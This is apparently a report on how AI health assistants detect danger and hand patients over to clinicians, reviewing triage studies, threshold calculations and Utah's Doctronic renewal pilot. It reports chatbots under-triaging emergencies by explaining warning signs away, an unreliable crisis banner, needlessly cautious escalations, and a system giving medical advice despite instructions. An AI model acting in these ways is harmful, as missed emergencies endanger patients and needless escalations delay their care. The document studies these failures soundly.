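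However, the same words may lead to a handover on one occasion and a renewal on another, and a patient who keeps insisting that he is fine may sway the decision. There is also no rule for an auditor to read in advance.

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to when it should hand over. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, asked each chatbot to state its confidence in every decision. The chatbots answered "high" 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 emergencies they under-triaged, so a rule to hand over whenever confidence was below "high" would have caught none of those emergencies.

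| Method | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions with rules | Signs that patients would not volunteer, such as pregnancy or poor sleep | Anything the questions leave out; false or careless answers |
| Keyword rules | Plain statements at any point in the conversation | Euphemisms, misspellings and other languages |
| Separate classifier | Familiar dangers in unfamiliar words | Rare dangers; signs spread over several messages, if it reads them singly |
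| Language model's judgement | Combinations and circumstances that nobody listed | Signs that it mentions and then discounts |

A patient may also never mention a warning sign. Asking directly can sometimes reveal it, but high blood pressure may show up only on a home monitor, and a second prescription from another doctor may show up only in pharmacy records.

### Following a published flowchart

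With flowcharts written by clinicians, a system can use a language model without leaving the medical decision to it. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at the University of California San Diego. It uses 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association's family medical guide. Each is a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in advice such as self-care, an appointment or emergency assessment.

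Suppose a 35-year-old man writes that he has had a stomach ache for a few hours. The system compares his age, sex and opening sentence with the flowchart descriptions, finds the ten closest and has a language model choose one. It then asks him the flowchart's first question in friendly words. When he replies, another step checks whether the reply is on topic, answers the question and is certain, and whether it means yes or no. The system moves to the next box only when the answer is clear. Otherwise, it asks again.

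Liu and colleagues tested the system on patients simulated by four language models. The system chose the right flowchart for 84.7% of 2,000 opening sentences, and most of its errors confused related symptoms such as chest pain and breathlessness. It handled 99.1% of 37,200 replies acceptably, including the times it asked again. It confidently misread 1.9% of short replies, compared with 0.3% of vague ones, because it usually asked again when a reply was vague.

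Small errors add up over a conversation. If the system misreads 0.9% of replies and the errors are independent, it will read ten replies correctly about 91% of the time. It will both choose the right flowchart and read all ten replies correctly about 77% of the time. Some of the patients affected by an error would come to no harm. For example, the flowchart for breathlessness may well ask about chest pain too.

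A more serious weakness is that the system repeats its question when a reply is off topic. If a patient answering questions about a stomach ache writes "hang on, my left arm has gone numb", the system would treat the message as off topic and repeat its question, which could be disastrous. A flowchart system needs another detector that checks every message for emergencies.

### The ChatGPT Health test

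Most published tests examine the language model's own judgement. The best known is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature Medicine* paper from Mount Sinai in New York. Its 60 vignettes, or short written cases, cover 30 medical scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that adds findings such as blood tests and vital signs.

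The team then made 16 variants of each vignette by changing the patient's race and sex, adding or removing a relative or friend who played the symptoms down, and adding or removing an obstacle to care such as lack of insurance. ChatGPT Health answered all 960 messages and had to choose one of four levels for each: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had already set the correct level for each case, and for half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

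According to the paper's supplement, the test ran from 9 to 11 January 2026, just after the product's launch, and the study log recorded the underlying model as gpt-5-mini with its "thinking" mode. The results describe the product as it was then, running that model.

Among the vignettes with a single correct level, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale. It was right for 93% of the cases that needed a doctor within weeks and 77% of those that needed one within two days. It was right for only 35% of the patients who could safely stay at home. It usually advised these patients to make an unnecessary appointment, but never sent them to the emergency department.

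It under-triaged 33 of the 64 emergency responses (52%), each time advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. Those 64 responses came from only two scenarios. Of the 33 errors, 28 concerned a 36-year-old with asthma who was still wheezing after four uses of a rescue inhaler. The other five concerned a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication in which lack of insulin makes the blood acidic and which can kill without prompt treatment.

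A supplementary test used four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Including these responses would have lowered the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. The 52% figure therefore applies to two difficult scenarios and should not be read as the share of all emergencies that the product misses.

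Some vignettes included a relative who played down the symptoms, a detail that news accounts emphasised. These statements affected the advice mostly where two levels of urgency were acceptable. In those vignettes, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with such a statement and in 8 of 240 without one. Of the 32 shifts, 30 stayed within the acceptable range, and only 21 of all 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. In the clear-cut urgent and emergency cases, the statements did not significantly change under-triage. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, although the study was too small to rule out an important difference between Black and white patients.

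### The crisis banner

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, each in 16 variants. The banner appeared at least once for only four of the 14 vignettes. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and in none when the message also included normal blood results.

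The banner was unreliable in every group. According to the counts in the supplement, it appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) for patients who had thought of a method, 23 of 96 (24%) for those with active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 (6%) for a patient with passive thoughts, such as wishing not to wake up. The team describes the pattern as inverted, with the banner appearing less reliably for patients at higher risk. That conclusion is stronger than the counts support, because one or two scenarios determine the order of the groups.

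Even so, this is a serious failure for a safeguard. A clinic could not use such a banner as a hard stop, which must fire every time a patient reports the same thing.

### Replies and a retest

OpenAI objected to the study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* reports that the company told CNBC the product is meant for ongoing conversations in which users ask follow-up questions and add context. The test did forbid this, since each message told the model to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first.

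In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave one variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original prompt, 17% of the models' responses to the emergency vignettes under-triaged the patient. All of these errors occurred in the version of the asthma vignette without test results.

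The team then rewrote the cases in a patient's style and let the models answer freely, and the rate rose to 50%. When the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter, the rate fell to 21%. Every free-text failure was advice like "get seen today, and go to the emergency department if your glucose is high". The scorers had to put this advice in the 24-to-48-hour category because the scale had no level for same-day care.

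A clinician who checked a sample of the scoring rated two answers of this kind as safe, and did not share the view of Ramaswamy and colleagues that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once. They based that view on asthma guidelines and say no experienced clinician would delay in this case. Much of the headline figure therefore depends on a case that doctors disagree about.

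An earlier version of the retest paper claimed that natural conversation corrected the models' triage, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say their newer results do not support this as a general claim. They did not test ChatGPT Health, so they cannot show that the product would do better in ordinary use. With their design, they also cannot tell a change in a model's advice from a change in how the scorers classified it.

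Conditional advice such as "go to the emergency department if your glucose is high" is a problem for an assistant that can hand over, because program code cannot act on it. The assistant has to ask for the reading, wait for the number and apply a rule to it. If the patient has no meter, the missing number should itself count as a reason to hand over.

### Tests of other models

Other tests have produced very different results, partly because they used different cases. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 112 psychiatric vignettes to 15 chatbots from eight companies, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies, always by one level. In less urgent cases, almost all their mistakes were over-triage, and they correctly triaged only about a fifth of the patients who needed to be seen within a week.

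*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three consumer chatbots in July 2026 on 150 questions about breathing problems, with free-text answers. Physicians graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the 50 high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%.

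The best results come from urology. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in Chinese in August 2026. Some vignettes included misleading cues, such as a relative's reassurance. GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.8-MAX and the health chatbot Ant Afu recognised every emergency in all three attempts. Kimi 3.0 missed the emergency in 1.3% of its responses to emergency vignettes, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 6.7%.

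The scores may be high because many emergencies in that test, such as a twisted testicle, have striking features. A response with the correct triage level could still give unsafe advice. The urologists found that 3.1% of all 900 responses contained a dangerous error, meaning one that could cause delay, harm or unsafe self-treatment.

The worst result came from a study in Japan, *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026), in which gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, under-triaged almost every red-flag case. For sudden severe headache, swollen lips with throat discomfort, and bleeding that would not stop, its most common recommendation was self-care. But the prompts told the model to behave as a layperson and avoid medical advice, which may have caused much of the failure. Clinicians had also not checked the reference answers.

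| Test | Models | Emergency responses under-triaged | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health, January 2026 | 52%; none in textbook emergencies | Two scenarios behind the 52% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Six models from three companies | 17%, 21% or 50%, depending on format | Same two scenarios |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 chatbots | 5.5% | Long messages containing every relevant fact |
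| Xiao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 | 8%, 16% and 22% | 50 high-risk questions |
| Cai and colleagues | Six models, August 2026 | 0% to 6.7% | 25 emergency vignettes in one specialty |
| Harada | gpt-4o-mini | 99.7% to 100% | Model told to act as a layperson |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because each team set a different task. Newer models are not always safer. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer versions in four model families and found that recognition of emergencies improved in two, stayed level in one and fell slightly in one. A company that changes the model behind its assistant therefore has to repeat its safety tests, even if the new version scores higher on general benchmarks.

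The Japanese audit and the San Diego flowchart system both used gpt-4o-mini. The model did very badly in the audit, where it had to choose an action for a red-flag case, and well in the flowchart system, where it only had to tell whether a reply meant yes or no. The cases and prompts differed too much for a fair comparison, but the results fit a sensible division of labour, in which the language model interprets the patient's words and written rules determine what happens next.

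### How models explain emergencies away

In several tests, ChatGPT Health identified the danger correctly but gave the wrong advice. The asthma patient had raised carbon dioxide in his blood. People breathing hard in an asthma attack usually have a low level, so a raised one suggests that they are tiring. ChatGPT Health called it "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within two days.

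Weilnhammer and colleagues found the same pattern in psychiatric cases. Chatbots often noted that a patient was deteriorating severely or could no longer keep himself safe, but then chose a lower level because he had no active suicidal intent or was not currently violent. A hard stop in program code prevents this because reassuring details cannot override it.

Some replies also considered only the patient's present state, not whether it was likely to worsen. One told the patient with ketoacidosis "You're not severely unstable now", which was true but no reason to wait, since ketoacidosis can worsen within hours. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the same focus on the present state explains why ChatGPT Health recognised strokes but missed the asthma attack. A stroke is usually obvious at once, while the sign of danger in the asthma case was twelve hours of wheezing that the inhaler had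 not stopped. An assistant can ask about the trend directly, for example "Is it better or worse than this morning?" and "How many times have you used your inhaler today?"

Normal test results can give false reassurance. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient with ketoacidosis in 5 of 16 responses when the message included blood results and in none when it did not. The results clearly showed ketoacidosis, but some responses emphasised the normal potassium and kidney values. In the suicide vignette, the crisis banner disappeared when the message included normal thyroid and blood test results, although neither test predicts whether a person will take an overdose.

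The effect is not consistent. In another suicide vignette, about a patient whose antidepressant had failed, the banner appeared more often with test results than without. Test results also improved the advice for patients who were not seriously ill. For instance, a negative throat swab stopped ChatGPT Health from sending people with a mild sore throat to a doctor. A sensible design would let the assistant use test results when giving advice but run the suicide detector only on the patient's own words.

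A chatbot's explanation is weak evidence of what caused its decision, because a model can generate a plausible reason for an answer that had another cause. Comparing its decisions when only one detail changes, such as whether the blood results are included, is more reliable. Developers can test their own assistant this way by sending it the same warning sign with and without a reassuring detail and checking that it hands over to a clinician both times.

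### What real patients leave out

Nearly all of these tests gave the model a complete description of the patient. In the psychiatric test, the typical message was 564 words long and contained every fact needed for the decision. A real patient may write only "been feeling weird and can't sleep" and wait for a reply.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured the difference in a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They gave each of 1,298 people in Britain a medical scenario and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

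When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and the model. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the participant's first message contained only part of the relevant information. Participants also failed to take up correct suggestions, sometimes because the model offered several and they could not tell which mattered. Small differences in wording could also be important. Two people described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency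 care.

The trial bears directly on OpenAI's defence of ChatGPT Health. Conversation can improve triage if the assistant asks for missing information, but the Oxford participants could converse with the models and this did not help them enough. The models were older, and the participants were acting out a scenario without feeling ill or afraid, so newer assistants and real patients could do better or worse. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji discusses both *Nature Medicine* studies and argues that real-world triage is the decisive test and that human clinicians still do better at it.

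Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test that would help settle the matter. Researchers would write the patient's answers in advance and reveal each one only if the assistant asks for it. An assistant that never asks whether the headache came on suddenly would have to decide without that information, as it would with a real patient.

### Combining the methods

A layered system runs several detectors on the same conversation, any of which can stop it. For an antidepressant renewal, the assistant would ask the fixed questions and code would apply the hard stops. Keyword rules and a classifier would check every message, and the language model could add handovers but not cancel them.

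The layers can also work in sequence when a message is ambiguous. Suppose a patient writes "I don't want to be here any more" while complaining about her job. The keyword rules find nothing, but the classifier gives the sentence a high score. The assistant then asks "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" and the code checks the answer. A yes or an evasive reply such as "not really" triggers the hard stop. If she clearly says no, the conversation continues and the exchange is marked for a clinician to read later.

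Extra layers of detection help less when they miss the same patients. If each of two detectors misses 10 of every 100 patients in danger and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only about one. But if they rely on the same language model, they may misread the same euphemisms and both miss five or six. Adding a fixed question to a language model therefore protects patients better than adding a second language model, because the question fails for different reasons. Each layer also adds false alarms, which limits how many layers a service can use.

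For each handover, the software should record which detectors fired and which did not. If the language model repeatedly identifies suicidal patients who answered "no" to the fixed question, the clinicians who review those cases can see that the question needs rewording.

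## Setting the threshold between missed cases and false alarms

A detector that scores how dangerous a conversation looks needs a cut-off above which the system hands over to a clinician. Raising the cut-off sends clinicians fewer patients who turn out to be fine, but leaves more patients who are in danger without a clinician. A designer can pick the cut-off by trial and error, but any choice implies a judgment about how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, and a short calculation shows what that judgment is.

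### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that a patient is in danger. Let C_miss be the extra harm the patient suffers in a missed case because no clinician stepped in. Let C_false be the burden of a needless handover, including the clinician's time and the patient's wait.

Handing over is a mistake only if the patient is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Carrying on is a mistake only if the patient is in danger, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. The assistant should therefore hand over when

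p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If clinicians judge a missed case to be 200 times worse than a needless handover, the threshold for handing over is a 1 in 201 chance that the patient is in danger, or about 0.5%. An example with 1,000 patients, each with a 0.5% chance of being in danger, confirms this. If a needless handover counts as one unit of harm, handing over all of them causes 995 needless handovers and 995 units of harm. Handing over none of them misses five cases and causes 1,000 units. The two totals are almost equal, as they should be at the threshold.

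Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published an equivalent rule in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975, for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In 1980 they added a middle range of probabilities in which the doctor should order a test before deciding. For an AI assistant, the easiest test is another question. If a headache has a 0.3% chance of being dangerous, the assistant can ask whether it came on suddenly. This takes ten seconds, and the answer may move the probability well above or below the threshold.

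How much worse a miss is than a false alarm depends on the danger. If a miss is 20 times worse, the threshold for handover is a 4.8% probability, and if it is 2,000 times worse, the threshold is 0.05%. An overdue cholesterol test and a possible overdose should not share a threshold, so one service needs several.

Choosing the ratio is a value judgement. Missed cases harm patients, while the company pays for the clinician's time, so the company should not choose the ratio alone. It should also put the ratio in writing, because the cut-off alone doesn't make that judgement obvious. A cut-off of 5% means that the company would accept one missed case to avoid 19 needless handovers.

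The rule also requires a true probability, which a classifier's raw score rarely is. If the score is a true probability, about one in 200 conversations that score 0.5% should prove dangerous. Checking this takes a lot of data. In 1,000 conversations with scores near the threshold, a true risk of 0.3% would produce about three dangerous cases and a true risk of 0.7% about seven, a difference that could be due to chance.

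### Why a hard stop ignores the calculation

With a hard stop, the warning sign alone triggers a handover to a clinician, whatever probability the software assigns. Suppose a patient admits to thoughts of suicide, then jokes about it and says the tablets are working. A model might estimate the risk at 0.2%, and with a threshold of 0.5%, the formula would allow the prescription renewal.

The estimate of p is least trustworthy in this kind of case, because reassuring details can sway a language model. The threshold may also be too low to test. If missing a suicidal patient is 10,000 times worse than making an unnecessary call, the threshold is about 0.01%, and checking an estimate that small would mean following up tens of thousands of patients. It is safer to decide in advance that everyone who reports the sign will speak to a clinician.

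Hard stops suit signs that are both serious and uncommon, so designers should still estimate how often a hard stop will fire. If one patient in 100 reports suicidal thoughts, 10,000 renewals will produce about 100 calls, which a service can staff. A hard stop for any back-pain red flag would have sent about four in five of the Sydney patients to a clinician.

### How rare dangers create work

Suppose 1% of an assistant's 10,000 conversations are dangerous, and it detects 95% of the dangerous ones. The table compares two levels of specificity.

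| | 90% specificity | 98% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases handed over | 95 | 95 |
| Dangerous cases missed | 5 | 5 |
| Needless handovers | 990 | 198 |
| Share of handovers that were needed | 9% | 32% |
| Clinician time at ten minutes each | 181 hours | 49 hours |

If these conversations took place in one week, the service would need between four and five full-time clinicians at 90% specificity and just over one at 98%. In theory, patients in danger are equally safe at either specificity.

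Raising specificity without losing sensitivity requires a better detector, because raising the cut-off on the same detector reduces false alarms but also increases missed cases. If a missed case is judged 200 times worse than a needless handover, avoiding 792 needless handovers offsets just under four extra missed cases (792 / 200 = 3.96). A higher cut-off that avoided that many handovers would therefore be an improvement if it missed eight patients instead of five, but not if it missed ten.

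### Doctronic's first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises the state's published data sheet on the program's first five months. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, for reasons including complications and the need for new laboratory work. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

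The accounts in the data sheet do not report sensitivity or specificity, but the percentages can be used to estimate them. Physicians did not accept 9% of the recommendations and instead asked for more information, such as a laboratory result. The table counts each of these cases as a handover that the AI should have made, and scales the results to 1,000 requests.

| | Clinician needed | Clinician not needed |
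|---|---|---|
| AI escalated (280) | 193 | 87 |
| AI recommended renewal (720) | 65 | 655 |

Sensitivity is 193 / (193 + 65), or about 75%, and specificity is 655 / (655 + 87), or about 88%. These estimates assume that the 69% applies to every escalation. Fierce Healthcare reports that figure for clinical escalations, so the results would change if some of the 28% were escalated for other reasons, such as a failed identity check.

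If only 1% of conversations were dangerous, an assistant with 88% specificity would produce mostly false alarms. Doctronic's handovers were mostly appropriate because about a quarter of its requests needed a clinician by this count, many of them probably for routine reasons such as an overdue blood test.

A sensitivity of 75% is a strict estimate because it counts requests for a laboratory result as missed handovers, even though such a request doesn't mean the physician found the renewal unsafe. A second physician reviewed these cases and usually thought the extra information unnecessary. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate. Counting only the remaining 3% as missed handovers raises sensitivity to about 90%.

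That figure is biased upward, however. The second physicians reviewed only cases in which the first had asked for more, so their verdicts could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second review of the accepted renewals might have found some that the first physician should have questioned.

The State of Utah's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, any system would find it hard to score much above 91%, because the reviewers themselves sometimes disagree. But two physicians can also agree because neither has the relevant fact. The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if it never asked about a recent fall, they could not take the fall into account.

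A patient's full medical record might fill some of these gaps. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the electronic record held by the patient's usual in-person provider. The state's slides list improved requirements for records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot.

Doctronic rated the early disagreements on a published scale of medical risk, and all fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, warns in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) against treating renewals as low-risk, because they often require judgement about overdue tests, new side effects and interactions. A sensitivity of 75% might be tolerable if the missed cases are overdue cholesterol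 tests, but not if they include a suicidal patient. The state should therefore publish sensitivity separately for each level of risk.

The physicians who judged the AI worked for Doctronic and saw its recommendation before giving their own opinion, which can make agreement more likely. The state has since started an independent review.

Fierce Healthcare also cautions that the sample was small. If it contained 250 requests, the sensitivity estimate would be based on about 64 cases, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 85%. The sample would include even fewer dangerous cases. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a similar limit in a Boston study of AMIE, Google's experimental history-taking system. None of the study's 98 supervised conversations needed a safety stop. If 1% of conversations were dangerous, only about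 one would be expected in a sample that size, so the result is almost no evidence of how many emergencies AMIE would miss.

### What too many handovers do

Clinicians who receive many false alarms may stop paying attention to them, which is called alert fatigue. The best evidence comes from software that warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies while they prescribe. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Many of those overrides were reasonable, but a doctor who is usually right to dismiss a warning gets into the habit of dismissing them.

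In a 2017 study of 112 primary-care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received in a visit. Repeated reminders about the same patient also lowered acceptance.

A handover is harder to dismiss than a pop-up because a patient is waiting, so a clinician is more likely to rush the review than to skip it. In the 90% column of the earlier example, she would see about ten needless cases for every dangerous one, and by the end of the week she may be approving renewals after reading only the first line of the summary.

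False alarms also delay the patients who need help. Suppose one clinician takes ten minutes over each handover, and patients arrive at random. If three arrive per hour, the clinician is busy half the time and the average wait is five minutes. If 5.4 arrive per hour, she is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is 45 minutes. An 80% increase in arrivals has made the wait nine times as long. Seeing the most urgent patients first helps, provided that the software has ranked them correctly.

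In a parallel from disaster medicine, Eric Frykberg compared ten terrorist bombings in a 2002 paper and found that more of the critically injured died where rescuers had sent more lightly injured people for urgent care (over-triage). Crowding is a plausible explanation, but larger or more chaotic attacks could have caused both the over-triage and the deaths, so the comparison does not prove that over-triage killed people.

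Patients may learn to ignore warnings too. The clearest evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that a rise of one standard deviation in an area's false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more tornado deaths. A patient whom an assistant has twice sent to hospital for what turned out to be indigestion could ignore a third warning, although evidence from tornadoes can only suggest this.

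A detector can raise many alarms and still miss most cases, and lowering the cut-off on one this weak mostly adds work. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues reported on a widely used hospital alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the University of Michigan, it fired in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

### How accurate human telephone triage is

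Nurses who assess patients by telephone also miss emergencies. Linda Huibers and colleagues reviewed studies of out-of-hours telephone triage in 2011 and found that it was safe for 97% of all callers and 89% of callers with highly urgent problems. When researchers had actors call and describe dangerous symptoms, triage was safe in only 46% of those calls.

Differences in the cases probably explain much of the gap between 89% and 46%. Researchers write test calls to be difficult, as with the two scenarios behind ChatGPT Health's 52% under-triage rate. A fair comparison between nurses and an assistant would use the same callers for both.

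In a 2007 Dutch study by Paul Giesen and colleagues, simulated patients made 352 calls to out-of-hours services. The nurses judged urgency correctly in 69% of calls, underestimated it in 19% and overestimated it in 12%. Their estimated sensitivity was 76% and their specificity 95%. That sensitivity is close to the harsh estimate for Doctronic, but the two aren't comparable because the nurses were judging how urgently new symptoms needed care, while Doctronic's AI was checking renewals for patients already on treatment.

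The chatbots in the psychiatric test tended to over-triage, unlike the Dutch nurses, who tended to under-triage. Software can also make human services more cautious. NHS 111 is a telephone line in England on which trained call handlers without clinical qualifications follow computer prompts. Janette Turner and colleagues found that emergency ambulance incidents rose by 2.9% in the areas that piloted it, compared with areas without the service.

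Triage advice also has to be followed to help the patient. A 2012 review by Lindsay Blank and colleagues found that between 56% and 98% of callers followed the advice they received, depending on the study. An assistant that only gave advice would therefore fail to get some patients to a clinician, even if its sensitivity were perfect.

### Caution and access to care

The case for erring towards handover is strongest when a system is new, because its sensitivity is uncertain and missed cases may stay hidden for months. Needless handovers are visible at once, and engineers can reduce them later. Utah accepts this argument. The data sheet quoted by TechTarget calls overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome" and says the state is in no rush to reduce it, although doing so safely would eventually improve access.

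Overcaution also does little harm to Doctronic's patients during the pilot's first phase, because a physician reviews every request anyway. In the second phase, approved renewals can go straight to the pharmacist, but escalated patients must wait for a physician, so an overly cautious escalation causes a needless delay.

Clinicians may also become harder to reach. Medical Economics (2026) cites a projection by the Association of American Medical Colleges that the United States could be short of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital system in Utah, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035.

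Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle makes the access argument more strongly. He told Fierce Healthcare that not taking medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. But that 30% includes people who cannot afford their drugs, whom a faster renewal would not help. Three months into the pilot, the state had only anecdotal evidence of benefits such as round-the-clock availability and service in several languages.

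The harm caused by delay is part of C_false, so it raises the threshold. Suppose the clinician time and inconvenience of a needless handover are 1/200 as bad as a missed case. If one needless handover in 50 also leaves a patient without tablets long enough to cause harm as bad as a missed case, C_false rises from 0.005 to 0.025 of C_miss, and the threshold rises from 0.5% to about 2.4%. If the service answers quickly enough to prevent that harm, the threshold falls back to 0.5%. A company that wants a cautious assistant therefore has to pay for enough clinicians to respond before patients run out of medicine.

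Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after reviewing its overly cautious decisions. By the estimate above, 87 escalations per 1,000 requests were unnecessary, but 193 were appropriate, and a looser cut-off could keep some of the appropriate ones from reaching a clinician. The company would also save clinician time by escalating less. Relaxing one trigger at a time is safer than moving a general cut-off. If, for example, physicians dismissed nearly every escalation for a slightly late cholesterol test, Doctronic could give patients a longer grace period for that test without changing the trigger for black stools.

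## Carrying out the handover

Once a trigger fires, the assistant has to stop the risky task, tell the patient what happens next, choose a recipient based on how urgent the case is, send a summary, get an acknowledgement from a named person and check on patients who drop out. Software can stop the task instantly, but the later steps depend on people who may be busy or asleep.

Suppose a patient renewing venlafaxine writes "I don't want to be here any more". The assistant asks about suicide, and the patient answers "not really", which triggers a hard stop.

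### Stopping the task

The assistant should pause the renewal rather than cancel it. If it cancels the renewal and a clinician then decides that the tablets are safe, the clinician and the patient both have to start again.

The freeze must apply to the patient, not just to the chat, or she could open a new session, answer "no" to the suicide question and collect the tablets. Doctronic already checks patients' identity to stop anyone getting extra refills through several accounts, according to its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The same check could keep the freeze in place across sessions.

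Sometimes the warning sign appears after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy. The service then has to phone the pharmacy and ask it to hold the tablets, so it needs a number that pharmacy staff answer.

### Telling the patient what happens next

The patient needs to know what has stopped, who will contact her, how and by when, and what to do if she gets worse before then. For example, the assistant could say, "I've paused your refill. A clinician will call the number ending in 42 within ten minutes. If you think you might hurt yourself before then, call 988 or 911." The assistant should state only a time that the service can keep, since a patient who is told ten minutes and waits an hour may give up on the call.

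Designers also have to decide whether to tell the patient what triggered the handover. A patient who learns that her answer about suicide stopped her refill may try to retract the answer. But a vague message about "a technical issue" is dishonest and may lead her to get the tablets elsewhere. It is better to give the reason and make sure that changing the answer cannot restart the refill.

While she waits, the assistant can ask where she is, whether anyone is with her and whether she has taken anything. It can also repeat safety instructions that clinicians wrote in advance. It should not estimate her risk, tell her she will be fine or try to counsel her. Counselling her could also break the Illinois law on AI in therapy.

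Telling a language model not to give medical advice does not reliably prevent it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google system called g-AMIE, in which a second program checked every reply for individual medical advice and could rewrite it up to three times. Only 90% of its consultations were free of such advice. During a crisis, the assistant should therefore choose from fixed messages instead of composing its own.

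### Choosing who takes the case

In a medical emergency, the patient or someone with them should usually call 911, because the dispatcher can question them directly and tell them what to do until the ambulance arrives. If the patient cannot or will not call, a clinician has to do it.

The recipient must also accept that kind of case, and this needs checking. Clinicians at the telehealth company MDLIVE, for example, treat depression, but the company's *Behavioral Health Treatment Agreement* puts suicidal thinking outside their scope and tells patients in crisis to call 911 or go to an emergency room. If an assistant sent the venlafaxine patient to a service with such terms, the clinicians there would send her elsewhere.

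Every route needs a fallback. For a "clinician now" case, the software might ring one clinician for two minutes, then another, then a supervisor. If nobody answers within five minutes, it should connect the patient to a crisis line and keep trying the clinicians.

### What the summary should contain

A clinician about to phone a suicidal patient has perhaps half a minute to read. For the venlafaxine patient, the summary could read:

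> URGENT: possible suicidal thoughts. A 34-year-old woman is renewing venlafaxine 75 mg. At 22:14 she wrote, "I don't want to be here any more." When the assistant asked about suicide, she answered, "not really." It is unknown whether she has a plan. She is alone at home in Provo; her address and phone number are attached. She has six tablets left. The renewal is on hold. She expects a call by 22:25.

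The patient's exact words matter because a fair paraphrase, such as "patient expressed low mood", could sound far less urgent. Program code should copy them from the conversation, since a language model may soften or invent a quotation. The clinician should be able to open the full transcript with one click.

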